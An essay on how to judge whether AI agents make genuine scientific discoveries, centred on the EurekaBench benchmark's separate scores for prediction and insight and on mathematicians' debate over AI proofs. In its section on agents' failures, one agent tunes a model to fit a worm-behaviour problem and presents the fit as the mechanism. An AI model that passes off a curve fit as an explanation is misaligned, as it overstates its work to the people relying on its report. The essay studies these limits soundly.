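A grader who tested theories of gravity only against Mercury's orbit would accept one much worse than general relativity. In 1894, the astronomer Asaph Hall had already matched the orbit by changing the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law from 2 to about 2.00000016, which fit the observation but didn't explain it. General relativity also predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by about 1.7 arcseconds, which astronomers confirmed during an eclipse in 1919. The grader should therefore also test predictions about phenomena that didn't inspire the theory.

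The exact cutoff matters too. In 1911, Einstein published a calculation of how much the Sun bends starlight, based on the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. His result was about half the correct value. A model trained on this paper would start with one of the central ideas of general relativity, although Einstein still needed four more years to complete the theory.

Passing the test would be strong evidence of originality if the training data were clean. A scanned book from 1905 may have a modern introduction, and a wrongly dated article could give away the answer. The wording of the question could also steer the model, because whoever writes it knows the answer. Failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on, so a model might fail because it had learned too little. One discovery is also a small sample,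 though researchers could repeat the test with other discoveries and dates.

A cheaper version is to hide the outcome of past research from an existing model during the test. *Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses such tasks and blocks the agent's access to the hidden data and outside sources of answers, but this can't remove what the model learned in training. The paper also includes challenges whose outcomes nobody knows yet. These avoid that problem but can take months or years to grade.

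### Scoring explanations as well as predictions

Hall's exponent shows that an accurate prediction isn't always an insight. In *EurekaBench*, released in October 2026, Geng and colleagues tried to score the two separately, using 26 real scientific problems they developed with ten scientists. Ten of the problems are from neuroscience, seven from astrophysics, three each from plasma physics and computer science, two from geophysics and one from chemistry. Each involves a puzzling observation that scientists have only partly explained.

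The agent can usually experiment on a simulator or an existing set of simulations. It submits a written explanation, or *mechanism*, with a program that makes predictions from it and a log of its experiments. The mechanism then goes through three checks:

1. *Constraint tests* check that it doesn't contradict basic assumptions of the field.
2. *Predictive accuracy* measures how well its program predicts held-out data.
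3. *Insight questions* test what else a scientist could learn from it.

The 306 insight questions average about 12 per problem. One problem, about how Antarctic ice shelves flow, has nine, including whether the mechanism explains why ice deforms differently when stretched than when compressed, and which measurements determine its viscosity. The questions come from published findings, open questions in those studies and the experts' own ideas.

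Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, apply the constraint tests and insight questions. For the insight questions, they can run new experiments but must not change the mechanism or fill its gaps from their own knowledge. The *conditioned score* pools the points for prediction and insight, but is zero if the mechanism fails any constraint test.

| Agent | Conditioned score | Predictive accuracy | Insight | Problems with a failed constraint (of 26) |
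|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.8% | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.7% | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.3% | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.4% | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.4% | 42.7% | 26.9% | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14.6% | 29.9% | 24.4% | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.9% | 28.8% | 25.2% | 16 |
| Existing human solutions | 63.7% | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 |

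GPT-6 Astra, which had nearly perfect results on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted setup, predicted almost as well as the scientists but earned less than half as many insight points. Claude Fable 5.1 had the same predictive accuracy as GPT-6 Astra but scored much higher on insight.

Predictive accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of an agent's explanations. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of agents on the same problem, leaving out ties. In 39.9% of comparisons, the agent with the more accurate predictions had the lower insight score. If accuracy and insight were unrelated, the figure would be about 50%. In astrophysics, five agents had nearly equal predictive accuracy (67.1% to 69.8%), but their insight scores ranged from 33.6% to 63.4%.

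### What the agents missed

Experts who read the logs found that agents often stopped once they had a good fit. In a problem about how worms zigzag toward food, one agent adjusted the strength of the connections between nerve cells until its model produced the right response, then presented the result as the mechanism. In the fusion problem, Claude Fable 5.1 noticed that an effect might come from a simulator setting but didn't change the setting to find out, though it could have.

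Some failures may be due to unclear tasks. In a problem about how worms navigate, GPT-6 Astra reported that the simulator returned voltages and calcium levels, but that nobody had defined the "steering" signal the model was supposed to explain. It submitted its work as a checkpoint and said it had established no mechanism. Claude Fable 5.1 chose its own measure of steering and went ahead. Geng and colleagues list both cases as failures to test the behavior in question. If GPT-6 Astra was right that the definition was missing, though, its answer was the more honest of the two.

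The instructions also affected how much insight agents produced. On two problems, Geng and colleagues told Claude Fable 5.1 that a good mechanism should open up new research as well as make accurate predictions. The contribution of insight to its score rose by 10.0 percentage points on one problem and 7.9 on the other. So part of the gap may come from how agents interpret the task, although two problems are too few to say how much.

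### How large is the insight gap?

The comparison favors the human scientists because the questions rely on their findings and because they had far more time, while each agent had four hours and one high-end processor. But the agents may have learned about some of the original research in training, which would help them even though Geng and colleagues blocked those papers during the test.

Other evidence suggests the agents' scores are too high. Experts thought some automated verdicts were too generous, because a judge may accept a confident conclusion without checking that it follows from the mechanism. A fusion expert preferred Claude Fable 5.1's submission to the others they had reviewed but compared it to the work of a master's student. The experts didn't regrade all 306 questions, so nobody knows whether the generous verdicts outweigh the credit agents lost for unlisted discoveries.

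The score also depends on whether judges credit only what the agent itself understood. In the main test, a judge could start from the agent's mechanism, run further experiments in the simulator and find a consequence the agent had never noticed. In a separate test, the judges had no simulator and credited only insights that the agent had stated and deliberately tested. Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%. The higher score is a reasonable measure of how much a scientist could learn from the mechanism, but a weaker measure of how much the agent understood. The separate test also had stricter instructions, such as answering "no" when in doubt, so the lack of a simulator doesn't explain the whole drop.

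These problems make the exact size of the gap uncertain, but they don't explain all of it. The questions' bias toward human findings can't explain why every agent failed the constraint tests on at least ten problems, or why agents with equal predictive accuracy scored so differently on the same insight questions.

### Is a solved problem understood?

Mathematicians have had a similar argument about proofs. In their September 2026 declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 25 Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can now solve major open problems, but argued that solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding.

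Solving a famous problem became a good proxy for greater understanding because people usually had to develop new ideas to do it. Those ideas helped with other problems, and the people who found them could teach them. An AI system might reach a correct proof through a long search that produces no general idea, or its proof might contain a general idea that nobody extracts. In either case, the solution would no longer be good evidence that anyone understood more.

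One reply is that a checked solution is knowledge that people can study. They can stop looking for a counterexample because they know the statement is true. They can also simplify the proof, look for its key step, and try the method on other problems. For instance, one of AlphaEvolve's constructions led to a paper by Terence Tao, although no one had scored the construction for insight.

This reply is right about what becomes possible, but it doesn't show that the study will happen or succeed. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Other mathematicians have since simplified and formally verified the proof, but there is still no proof that a person could check by hand. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It first appeared as 17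 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. A 76,000-line version followed within days, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed it by computer. That is a big improvement for anyone who wants to study the proof, though a shorter proof isn't necessarily more illuminating.

The two sides mostly disagree about what to reward. A checked proof deserves full credit if the aim is to establish whether a conjecture is true, but if the aim is understanding, the evaluator has to find out what the proof lets people do that they couldn't do before.

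Geng and colleagues cite BoxingGym, a benchmark that applies a similar idea to scientific models. One agent writes an explanation, and a second agent uses it to predict outcomes it hasn't seen. An evaluator could score the explanation by comparing the second agent's accuracy with and without it, so a rise from 40% to 70% would score 30 points. The evaluator wouldn't need to list the right insights in advance.

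The result would depend on what the reader has to predict. Hall's exponent would help as much as general relativity in predicting Mercury's orbit, but it wouldn't help in predicting how the Sun bends starlight. The result would also depend on the reader, because another AI model might benefit from an explanation that no person could follow. Testing human readers would be slower and more expensive, and each explanation would need new readers, because someone who had already understood one answer could no longer fairly test the next.
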